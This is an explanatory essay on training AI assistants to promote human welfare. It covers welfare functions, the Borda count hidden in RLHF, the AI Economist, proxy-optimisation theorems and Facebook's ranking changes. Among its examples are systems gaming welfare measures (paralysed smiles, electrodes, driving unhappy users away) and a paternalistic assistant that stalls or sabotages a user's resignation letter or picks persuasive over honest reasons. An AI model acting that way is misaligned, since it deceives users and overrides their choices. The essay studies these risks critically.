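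In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used the idea to train a coding assistant. They took programs that people had written, picked a random point in each, and used a language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch that was still predictable, then stop. It therefore wrote the routine code and left the next real choice to the programmer. The training needed examples of human code, but no ratings or verifiable rewards.

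In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In simulations, an artificial programmer solved problems at more than twice the rate with one small model trained this way as with the strongest alternative. The human study was small and measured preference and use, so it doesn't show whether the programmers were better off in any wider sense. The method only approximates empowerment, under assumptions about how predictable text relates to human control.

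Having more options is not always useful. Suppose one job-search tool lets the accountant choose from 1,024 colour schemes but doesn't let her apply for anything. Another has only one setting, which lets her choose between reliably getting a new job and keeping her old one. The first tool gives her 10 bits of empowerment and the second gives her 1.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant maximising empowerment can prefer the equivalent of the colour schemes. They compare empowerment with a measure of whether people can achieve their goals:

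power = log₂ of the sum of *C*(*g*)^ζ over all candidate goals *g*

Here *C*(*g*) is the probability that the person would achieve goal *g* if she pursued it. The exponent ζ is at least 1, and higher values favour goals she can achieve reliably. If the accountant's possible goals are to leave or to stay, the colour-scheme tool lets her achieve only the second, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0. The other tool lets her achieve either, so her power is log₂ 2 = 1.

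This measure gives the right answer here, but someone has to list the candidate goals. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment, power and a related measure were correlated but agreed on the best situation only about half the time. They don't claim that any of the three is a safe objective on its own.

### Over what period

Suppose the accountant rates her mood at 6 out of 10 every month she stays in her job. If she resigns, she has three months at 4 while she looks for work, followed by nine months at 8. Over the first three months, her average mood is higher if she stays, at 6 rather than 4. Over six months the averages are equal, and over a year the average is higher if she resigns, at 7 rather than 6.

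A developer can also count the whole year but give less weight to later months. Resigning still comes out ahead if each month counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, but staying comes out ahead if the factor is 0.7. Anderson and colleagues define long-horizon outcomes as effects that can appear days, weeks or longer after a conversation. This definition covers both the three bad months and the nine good ones, so a developer who accepts it still has to choose an end date and the weights.

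### For whom

A welfare objective could cover only the user, everyone a reply affects, or everyone who uses the system. Anderson and colleagues point out that current training mostly counts the current user's satisfaction and largely leaves out effects on other people.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies mathematically how one algorithm can serve people with different tastes. The algorithm narrows a list of options, and each person then picks from the shorter list, sometimes making a mistake. The paper compares two objectives. Utilitarian welfare is the average benefit across all types of people, weighted by how common each type is. Uplift requires every type to do better with the algorithm than without it.

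The objectives can require different algorithms. Song and colleagues prove that an algorithm that maximises utilitarian welfare always ranks the options in the same way. But in some cases only a partly random algorithm achieves uplift, because a fixed list may never include what a minority wants.

A system that promotes welfare may not share the user's preferences. Suppose Alice prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but confuses routes 1 and 2 10% of the time, and a map shows her the two routes it ranks highest. If the map shared her ranking, it would show her routes 1 and 2, and she would have a 10% chance of making a mistake. If it ranked route 3 above route 2, it would show her routes 1 and 3 and remove that chance, although its ranking would be further from her own.

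### How to combine people's scores

Suppose three people use an assistant, and the developer is choosing between policies P, Q and R. The table shows how well each person would fare under each policy.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 8 | **28** | **800** | 8 |
| R | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 729 | **9** |

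The utilitarian sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃, is highest under Q. A point counts equally whoever gets it, so a large enough gain for some people can outweigh any loss to others. The Nash product, *w*₁ × *w*₂ × *w*₃, is also highest under Q, but it penalises inequality more. Under P, one person has nothing, so the product is zero however much the others gain. The maximin rule picks the policy under which the worst-off person scores highest, which is R, and would still pick R if Q gave the first two people 1,000 points each.

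These rules need scores that are comparable between people. Suppose the third person uses the scale cautiously, and her real welfare is three times what she reports. The sums for Q and R become 44 and 45, so R wins. Q now wins under maximin, because its lowest score is 10 and R's is 9. Q still has the higher product, since multiplying one person's scores by a constant changes every product by the same factor.

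But the product depends on what counts as zero. If all three people would score 8 without the assistant, the developer might count only gains above that level. Q then gives gains of 2, 2 and 0, for a product of 0, while R gives 1, 1 and 1, for a product of 1. R is also the only policy that achieves uplift, because the third person loses under P and gains nothing under Q.

### The rule hidden in pooled comparisons

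RLHF also combines people's preferences, but its formula contains no explicit social welfare function. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that pooled comparisons rank options in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

In the example, the first two people prefer P to Q and Q to R, while the third has the opposite order. The Borda count, with 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, gives P 4 points, Q 3 and R 2. Majority voting also chooses P, which beats each of the others by two votes to one. Both methods choose the policy that leaves the third person with nothing, although P is the worst of the three by sum, product and lowest score.

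The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give any option any score. The best-fitting model predicts as many wins for each option as there are in the data, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score means more predicted wins, so options that win more often must have higher scores. Here the Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.47 for P, 0 for Q and −0.47 for R. If a policy initially chooses each option equally often and is trained with β = 0.1, the exact RLHF solution chooses P about 99% of the time.

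The comparisons record which option each person prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Training on their comparisons makes the assistant mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

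Pooled comparisons still rank options in the same order as average welfare if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option, as they might if raters only made random mistakes. The distributions differ in the three-person example, where everyone is equally well off under R but the third person is 8 points below the average under P.

More data or a better algorithm can't fully solve this problem. Suppose Q gave the third person 1 point instead of 8. Everyone would still rank the policies in the same order, so the comparisons would be identical, but Q's sum would fall from 28 to 21, the lowest of any policy. Any method that uses only comparisons must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

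The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the third person claims to like Q best, P and Q tie at 4 points.

Developers can at least look for cases where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested them on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick an assistant. One of the new models preferred it for 13.4% when replies were scored by the low end of their range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with the standard model's 68.2%. Using the low end resembles maximin, because a reply scores badly if it does badly on either helpfulness or harmlessness.

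Reward models with simpler scoring rules can do worse than the Borda count. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) considers linear reward functions, which score an option by adding up its weighted features. Fitting one with the Bradley–Terry model can place option A below option B even if every person prefers A. Micha describes another voting rule that avoids this failure. This rule would make feedback a fairer vote but would still not measure how much people gain or lose.

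### A tax policy trained on social welfare

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) trained a system directly on a social welfare function. It simulated a small economy in which artificial agents collected wood and stone, traded them for coins and built houses. A planner, also an AI system, set income tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years and shared the revenue equally among the agents.

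Each agent learned to maximise its own utility:

*u* = (*C*^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − *L*

Here *C* is the agent's money, *L* is the labour it has done, and η sets how quickly extra money loses value. The planner learned to increase social welfare, defined either as an average of the agents' utilities that gave more weight to those with lower pre-tax incomes, or as equality multiplied by productivity.

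Training was unstable because each change in taxes altered the agents' incentives, and each change in the agents' behaviour altered which taxes worked best. The researchers therefore introduced labour costs and taxes gradually, and exposed the agents to many random tax rates before the planner began optimising the rates.

"The AI Economist" first tested its tax planner in a simpler economy in which each agent made only one decision. Emmanuel Saez's formula already gives the best tax in such cases, and the planner learned almost the same rates. In the larger simulation with four agents, the planner's taxes beat Saez's formula by 8% on the weighted average and by 12% on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

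The planner taxed middle incomes at the highest rates and incomes just above and below them at lower rates, unlike a standard progressive or regressive tax. Some agents learned to reduce their tax by shifting income between years, but the planner still did better than the alternatives.

The choice of welfare function affected which policy looked best. Saez's tax always beat a simplified version of the US federal tax on the weighted average, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the rankings also depend on agents being limited to the actions in the simulation. Real taxpayers could emigrate or hire a tax adviser.

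An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), tested a learned tax in an experiment with people recruited online. The tax achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as Saez's formula, and did better on the welfare measure that gives more weight to people with lower incomes.

Zheng and colleagues say that their policies are not ready for real use. The main difficulty in applying the method to people is that the researchers defined welfare themselves. They could calculate every agent's utility exactly from its money and labour, whereas the developer of an assistant would have to find out how the accountant was doing.

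### Training a language model on welfare

Anderson and colleagues call for developers to train at least one widely available, optional mode of an AI assistant for long-term well-being. They write that existing alignment programmes don't train for long-term well-being. Their paper describes three ways to build the training signal, from cheapest to most expensive, but reports no experiments.

The easiest method is to score each reply for behaviour that psychologists associate with well-being. A scorer could check whether the assistant helps the accountant tolerate uncertainty instead of settling the question too soon, encourages her to consider her family's point of view, and keeps emotional support separate from agreement. The developer can do this without waiting to see how her life turns out. But the score depends only on the reply, so it is a forecast of her welfare, and researchers would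 first have to check that it predicts outcomes that matter.

A developer could also train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out, and use changes in its predictions to reward individual replies. Suppose the model predicts an outcome of 0.5 when the conversation begins. The assistant encourages the accountant to resign, and the prediction falls to 0.3. The assistant then asks about her savings, and the prediction rises to 0.7. The rewards for these replies are −0.2 and +0.4. A year later, the measured outcome is 0.6, so the developer adds a final correction of −0.1.

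The total is 0.1, which is the real outcome minus the first prediction. The intermediate predictions cancel out, whether or not they were accurate. This technique, called potential-based reward shaping, helps the system learn which replies mattered without changing which behaviour is best overall. But if the developer never measures the real outcome, nothing corrects the predictor's mistakes. The developer still has to decide what counts as a good outcome.

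The most expensive method is to compare whole conversations by their results and train the assistant to prefer those that led to less regret or greater clarity. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in them. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once. If the assistant repeats it for weeks, the user may take longer to look honestly at the situation, but a rater who judges one reply at a time would have no reason to object.

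Comparing outcomes requires a lot of data, because one conversation is a small part of a person's life. The accountant could have a bad year because of a recession or an illness. If one version of an assistant improved welfare by a tenth of a standard deviation, a conventional trial would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. Anderson and colleagues suggest first using voluntary follow-up questions to evaluate systems, and training on the answers only after researchers have validated them.

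They would also keep helpfulness, truthfulness and support for the user's own choices as separate targets, and limit manipulation and unjustified agreement. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes a technical target of flourishing, which includes health, meaning, character and close relationships. It proposes that users and communities decide which of these goals a system pursues, partly to avoid paternalism.

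### Benchmarks of flourishing

Several organisations have built benchmarks that measure how well finished AI models support people's welfare. These benchmarks are not used to train the models. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has 1,229 questions on seven areas, including relationships, finances and faith. Other language models are used to judge the answers.

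The overall result is a geometric mean, which applies the idea behind the Nash product to areas of life instead of people. A model that scored 90 in six areas and 10 in the seventh would have an ordinary average of 79 but a geometric mean of 66. Strong advice about money therefore can't fully make up for poor advice about relationships.

HumaneBench, from the company Building Humane Technology, tests models in 800 situations, such as a teenager worried about body image. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* (2025) reported that 15 models behaved acceptably in ordinary conditions. When the testers told the models to ignore human well-being, two-thirds became harmful, according to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*. This suggests that much of the models' protective behaviour depended on their instructions.

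MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers ten models and 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst at supporting learning, often because they did the student's thinking. One model at first gave a balanced answer about a job offer but, when pressed for a decision, told the user to turn it down, a problem that testing only the first reply would have missed.

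In a sample of these tests, experts agreed with the AI judge 80.5% of the time. But the user was also simulated, so the tests could not affect anyone's welfare. MIT Media Lab cautions that the scores measure behaviour and do not directly measure effects on users. If a developer used them as a reward, the system would be trained on the same kind of forecast as Anderson and colleagues' behavioural markers.

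### Advantages over ratings

Despite these difficulties, a welfare objective can include people who never rate the assistant. It can include the accountant's family as well as the accountant, and the sister whose brother would have apologised to her if an assistant had not taken his side. The developer would still need information about these people, but their interests would count even if the user didn't think of them when giving a rating.

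A welfare objective can also count benefits that arrive late. Advice that makes the accountant's next three months harder and the following nine better can score highly, even if she disliked it on the first evening.

If welfare is measured well, the assistant gets no reward for merely sounding helpful. The accountant might give a high rating that evening to false reassurance about her savings, but an objective based on what happened to her afterwards would penalise it.

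The formula also makes the developer's value judgements easier to inspect. Anyone can see whether it adds people's scores or protects the worst-off person, what period it covers, and whom it leaves out. Critics can propose a different rule and work out how the result would change, as Zheng and colleagues did when they trained their planner on two definitions of welfare. A developer who pools comparisons also chooses how to weigh people against each other, but may not realise it.

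## What goes wrong when a system optimises a measure of welfare?

Training an assistant on a welfare score can go wrong in two ways. The score may be a poor proxy for how people are doing. Or the score may be accurate and people may still have good reason to object to a system that pursues it, in which case the fault is in the idea of optimising welfare. A problem is of the second kind if it would remain even when the developer could measure welfare perfectly.

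### What the measure leaves out

Every practical measure of welfare omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission does serious harm. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, such as good mood and friendship. More of each is better, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The designer gives the system an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the system maximises that objective.

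They prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the objective mentions mood but not friendship, and the system has stopped with some friendship left. It could still raise its score by giving up a little friendship and spending the freed resources on mood, so the process has not settled down.

This outcome can still be better than the starting point. A further theorem gives two conditions under which the person is bound to end up worse off. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact for every *u*.) With some technical assumptions, this holds if each attribute brings less and less benefit for the resources it uses. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall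 far enough. True utility then eventually drops below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough for that level. Choosing the included attributes more carefully doesn't help if any are left out.

A case adapted from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows how this happens. Let *x* be the accountant's mood and *y* her friendships, and let her true welfare be *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources keep 2^*x* + 2^*y* at or below 20. Each extra point of either takes twice the resources of the last. The developer can measure only mood.

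| Stage | Mood (*x*) | Friendship (*y*) | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The system uses up spare resources | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| It trades some friendship for mood | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| It trades more | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| It can't raise mood any further | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The measured score rises at every stage, but true welfare peaks early and ends well below where it started. If friendship could fall to −10, for example because friends became enemies, mood would reach only 4.32 and true welfare would fall to −5.68.

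Neth makes two objections to the theorem. First, the minimum may not be low enough for any harm to occur. For example, if the accountant starts at 2 and 2, her welfare rises from 4 to 4.25, because friendship can fall only to 0. Second, the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although an incomplete objective can still do harm when there is such a limit.

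He proposes a simpler condition. Suppose some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave the person worse off than at the start. The accountant who starts at 3 and 3 meets this condition, because no state without friendship gives her more than 4.25. The condition is also more practical for a developer, who can ask whether the measure omits anything that people already have and whose loss no other gain could make up for.

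A measure of welfare can do as much damage by including the wrong things as by leaving things out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses objectives that give a small reward for a means to a goal as well as for the goal itself. Suppose reaching the goal gives 100 points, but more than 20 steps must pass before the system can reach it again, so its average reward is below 5 points a step. If the objective also gives 5 points for every step spent at the means, the best policy is to stay there forever. Similarly, if a welfare index rose slightly each month because the accountant had savings, a system optimising it could advise her to keep saving and never make the move she was saving for.

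These results concern optimisation taken to its limit. Neth stresses that they don't show how quickly outcomes get worse, so optimising a proxy may do good for a long time before it does harm. NeurIPS's meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also records a concern about whether the theorems apply to current real-world settings. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any error in the specification makes a catastrophic proxy possible. However, the proxy used in the proof is contrived, and more natural ones may lead to good outcomes.

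Omission is a fault in the proxy for welfare, and a complete objective would not have it. Human ratings leave out even more, so this fault is not a reason to prefer them.

### Updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is for the system to leave unchanged every attribute that its proxy objective doesn't include. A gain on the proxy would then be a real gain, but the system would have to avoid affecting a long and partly unknown list of things.

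Alternatively, people could check the state of the world at regular intervals and give the system a new objective or switch it off. Each objective should target the attributes that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. If the accountant's mood is at 2 and her friendships are at 3, improving her mood slightly takes half the resources needed to improve her friendships by the same amount, so mood is the right target for now. Once they are level, the developer has to stop the system or change its target.

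Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method improves true utility if the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react before the old objective stops working. If people also always pair the attribute that gives the most benefit per unit of resources with the one that gives the least, and can hold all the others constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

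Neth replies that the designer doesn't know how much each attribute matters in the current state, and would need to know this to choose the next objective. A designer who could measure friendship that well would have put it in the objective from the beginning. He suggests a less demanding version, in which designers optimise the best available proxy, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and then try to build a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether life is improving, but it doesn't guarantee a good result, and it relies on the system letting people switch it off.

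The weaker version is workable for a chat assistant. A developer who trained the assistant on users' mood could also ask a sample of users about their friendships, and stop training if they reported that their friendships had got worse. This would catch only the losses that someone had thought to check for.

### Machines rewarded by human happiness

A system can also raise its score without doing what the designer intended. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years about whether this would ruin a welfare objective. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected Asimov-style laws for robots because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes. He wanted machines to value human happiness instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result of this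 learning into more powerful machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were not.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. He warned against maximising average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He wanted the machine to behave more like a mother, who values each child and gives attention where it is needed. He also suggested rewarding predictions of future happiness, and counting health and wealth as well as happiness.

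Yudkowsky thought the measure itself was the problem. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes Yudkowsky's objection that a machine could satisfy the measure with a happiness drug or vast numbers of tiny mannequins. He argued that the machine would appear to work until it was powerful enough to produce either. In a later version of the argument, the machine fills the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

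In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that this story contradicts itself because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, replied that a machine that can tell two pictures apart may still not classify them as its designer would wish. Suppose the training examples are three smiles, marked as positive, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars, marked as negative. These examples fit a rule that accepts only human smiles, but they also fit one that accepts molecular smiley faces as well. The machine could learn either rule, because no molecular smiley face was among the examples. People reject the second rule because they know what the smiles were for, which the pictures don't show.

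Yudkowsky added that recognising smiles perfectly would not be enough, because a machine that counted only real human smiles could fix people's faces into a permanent smile. Hibbard had meanwhile revised his design so that people's agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness (Hibbard, 2006). Yudkowsky thought the machine would then mass-produce something that resembled people agreeing.

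Present-day AI models can easily tell a drawing of a face from a face, so Hibbard's confidence in recognition was justified for ordinary cases. But a measure that is accurate on ordinary cases can still fail on the unusual ones that a strong optimiser finds, as Gao and colleagues' smaller reward models did.

Hibbard later replaced smiles with long-term life satisfaction in his proposal, but *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) acknowledges that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, but considered it moot.

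His admission matters more than the smiley faces because better measurement doesn't remove the problem. If a machine altered the accountant so that she was delighted with any job, a perfect measure of her satisfaction would record a real improvement. The mistake is to treat satisfaction as the whole of welfare, or to let the system raise it by any means.

### Perverse instantiation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called this kind of failure perverse instantiation: a system satisfies the literal criteria of its goal in a way that violates its designers' intentions. In his examples, a system told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles in a grin, and one told to make them happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system might well understand that nobody wanted this, but its goal would still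 be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

A defender of welfare objectives can reply that the electrode example counts only against hedonism. If the objective includes friendship, knowledge and autonomy, a person wired to a pleasure device scores badly. This is a good reply to the example, but adding goods to the objective also gives the system more measurements to exploit.

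An assistant that can only write text has milder ways to raise the score. It could remind the accountant of everything that went well just before her follow-up survey, or persuade her to expect less from work. It could also be unhelpful to unhappy users so that they leave. If nine users rate their lives at 7 and one at 2, the average is 6.5, and it rises to 7 when the tenth leaves. This is a harmless-looking version of the danger Hibbard saw in averages. A developer who anticipates it can prevent it by continuing to count people after they leave.

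### People who are satisfied with too little

People can also adapt to bad conditions even when no machine influences them. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often learn to want little and to take pleasure in small comforts, so a measure of satisfaction understates what they lack. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows in India were a particularly deprived group.

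A system that used such answers to decide who needed help would have directed most of its help to the men. Likewise, if the accountant has got used to a bad employer, training an assistant on life satisfaction would do little to make it suggest anything better.

Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they are well nourished or can take part in public life. A developer could add medical records to the questionnaires, or measure which goals a person could achieve. Adaptation is therefore a fault in the proxy if welfare is more than satisfaction. The theory that welfare is only satisfaction implies that the widows really were doing well, which makes Sen's example an argument against the theory itself.

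The drawback of his answer is that once the developer gives the records more weight than the person's own report, the system is acting on somebody else's view of how her life is going.

### How many people does a welfare measurement need?

Suppose a developer has two versions of an assistant and wants to know which leaves people better off. The number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

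where *d* is the difference in average welfare, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

| Difference (*d*) | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 |

A difference of 0.05 is realistic for a product that people use every day. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott et al., 2025) compared people who left one of these platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who left for only one week. The longer break improved scores on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The researchers needed about 35,000 participants to detect these effects. If giving up Facebook entirely has such a small effect, changing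 how an assistant phrases its advice will probably have a smaller one.

Developers can collect a preference label from every conversation, and each label concerns a particular reply, whereas how a user's life turns out is very weak evidence about any one reply. If average welfare differs by 0.05 standard deviations between users of two versions of a system, a random user of the better version will be doing better than a random user of the worse one only 51.4% of the time.

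According to Anderson and colleagues, as the period grows, the feedback becomes sparse and noisy, and training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement. The system then gets very good at increasing that signal, while nobody measures the intended outcome.

Better questionnaires would help only a little, because most of the variation comes from real events in people's lives. Even a perfect measure of welfare would include the effects of those events.

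A trial with 6,300 people in each group is small for a large company. Two groups of that size would make up about one in 40,000 of the people who used ChatGPT each week in 2025. The developer can reduce the number needed by also measuring people's welfare before the trial. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score reduces each group to about 3,200. A developer could therefore test how a new version of an assistant affects welfare before releasing it to everyone.

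Training is much harder. If each of the 10,000 comparisons in one of Liang and colleagues' shopping tasks had required a separate trial with two groups of 6,300 people, the task would have needed about 126 million participants. A developer could train on predicted outcomes instead, but the system might learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

Collecting the outcomes also raises problems. Unhappy people may be less likely to answer a follow-up survey, and a larger sample doesn't correct that bias. Critics also fear that it would give companies an excuse to watch people's lives. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is difficult and want it to be voluntary, minimal and protective of privacy. They add that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives in the long run, and that nobody audits those effects.

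### The objection from paternalism

Suppose these difficulties were solved and an assistant knew that the accountant would be happier if she stayed in her job. She has decided to leave and asks for help with her resignation letter. An assistant that maximises her welfare has a reason to stall, emphasise the risks, or write a letter so weak that her manager talks her out of leaving. Hiding the second-best route on the map to stop Alice choosing it by mistake was a smaller example of similar behaviour.

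The objection is that this is her decision even if she is wrong. It applies to optimising welfare itself, because a more accurate measure would only make the assistant more confident in overruling her. Adding autonomy to the list of things that make a life go well helps somewhat, but the system could still sacrifice her autonomy for a large enough gain in something else on the list. Someone who thinks she has a right to decide will want a limit on what the assistant may do, however much welfare overruling her would produce.

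Laukkonen and colleagues see the danger in systems that contain hidden views about the good life and push users towards a narrow set of values, with kindness as the justification. They distinguish between guidance that people have authorised to bring their immediate actions into line with their deeper goals, and goals that somebody else defines or enforces for them.

Anderson and colleagues try to avoid crossing that line by giving users a choice. Their well-being mode would be optional, and users would also choose a role for the assistant. A *concierge* does what the user asks, a *collaborator* thinks the problem through with them, and a *coach* challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, citing evidence or the user's stated goals. The user can overrule it, change the goal or switch modes. Companies would have to disclose what each mode optimises for.

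If the accountant chose the coach, it might say that she had wanted six months of savings before leaving and has two. If she still wanted the letter, the assistant would write it. A friend who behaved like this would not usually seem paternalistic.

Under the proposal, the assistant would also watch for patterns over time, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress or lost sleep. It could then slow the conversation down, point out the pattern and ask whether the user would like a different mode. This could help somebody who is becoming delusional, but it requires the assistant to keep judging how its user is doing.

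Anderson and colleagues concede that an optional mode doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer people. They want these audited too. Most users never change a default, so the company's choice of default will often determine which mode they use.

Their reply leaves open what should happen when the accountant changes her mind. She may choose the coach on a calm Sunday, then want to switch it off on Thursday after an argument with her manager. If she can always do so, she may lose its protection when she most needs it. If the company makes switching harder, it favours her choice on Sunday over her choice on Thursday, and her consent doesn't settle which should prevail.

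A system's stated reasons are also a weaker safeguard when it is trained on outcomes. An assistant that is rewarded when she stays in her job has an incentive to choose the arguments most likely to persuade her, even if others matter more. The right to overrule the system protects people less if the system is good at talking them out of using it. Developers would need to check that the reasons are honest, because a welfare score does not measure honesty.

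Finally, users can consent only for themselves. If a man chooses the concierge mode and asks for a message telling his sister that their quarrel was all her fault, his choice of mode does not protect her. Anderson and colleagues want separate limits on harm to other people, and somebody other than the user has to set them.

### Well-being as a reason to change Facebook's feed

Social media companies began trying to optimise for something closer to welfare before the makers of chat assistants did. Their feeds select existing posts rather than write replies, but both kinds of company must choose what to measure.

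Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their theorem with a content feed. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard, so the designer optimises revenue and engagement. In their calculation, total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same eventually happens if the designer optimises any other pair of the four.

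In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive reading and watching. He cited research that contact with people we care about is good for well-being, and expected people to spend less time on the site. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) described how the company turned this aim into a score. A like earned a post one point, a reaction such as an angry face earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. The score also depended on how close the people interacting were to each other.

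Company researchers later warned that the change was having unhealthy effects and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told Facebook that they had made their messages more negative because negative messages now did better. According to the Journal, staff suggested corrections, but Zuckerberg did not want to apply one of them widely if it substantially reduced the interactions that the score counted.

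This was mainly a failure of the proxy. Facebook argued for the change on grounds of well-being, but the feed optimised comments and reshares, and angry arguments produce many of both. The Journal also reported that the company wanted to reverse a decline in such activity, so well-being was not the only motive. Facebook replied that its ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, and internal memos alone can't show how much of the anger the ranking caused. But the episode can't show that optimising for well-being makes people angrier, because the company never put a measure of well-being into the score.

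### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

Another of Facebook's projects came closer to measuring welfare. In *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020), The New York Times reported that the company had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to consider widely seen posts bad. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts users would consider bad and ranked those posts lower in the feed.

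In the first test, people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried demoting these posts less strongly. More of them stayed in people's feeds, but use of the site didn't fall, and the company approved this version.

The users were predicting welfare, including that of people other than the reader, which ordinary ratings leave out. Nobody established whether their predictions were right. Still, the test reduced what it was meant to reduce, and the company rejected the stronger version because it had another objective, engagement. A good measure of welfare does little if the developer will act on it only when doing so doesn't reduce engagement.

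### Asking users what they want to see

Perhaps companies could ask people what they want in their feeds instead of measuring welfare. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested this with Twitter users in early 2023. They collected the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had selected for each person and the posts that person would have seen in a chronological feed, and asked them about both.

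The algorithm showed people more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side. Readers said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose. When the researchers ranked posts by whether people said they wanted to see them, the results contained less anger and hostility but relatively more content from the reader's own side, which could strengthen echo chambers.

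Ranking by stated preference, a form of human feedback, did better than ranking by engagement on what users said they valued. But it still left out an effect on society that individual readers had little reason to consider.

### Recent field experiments

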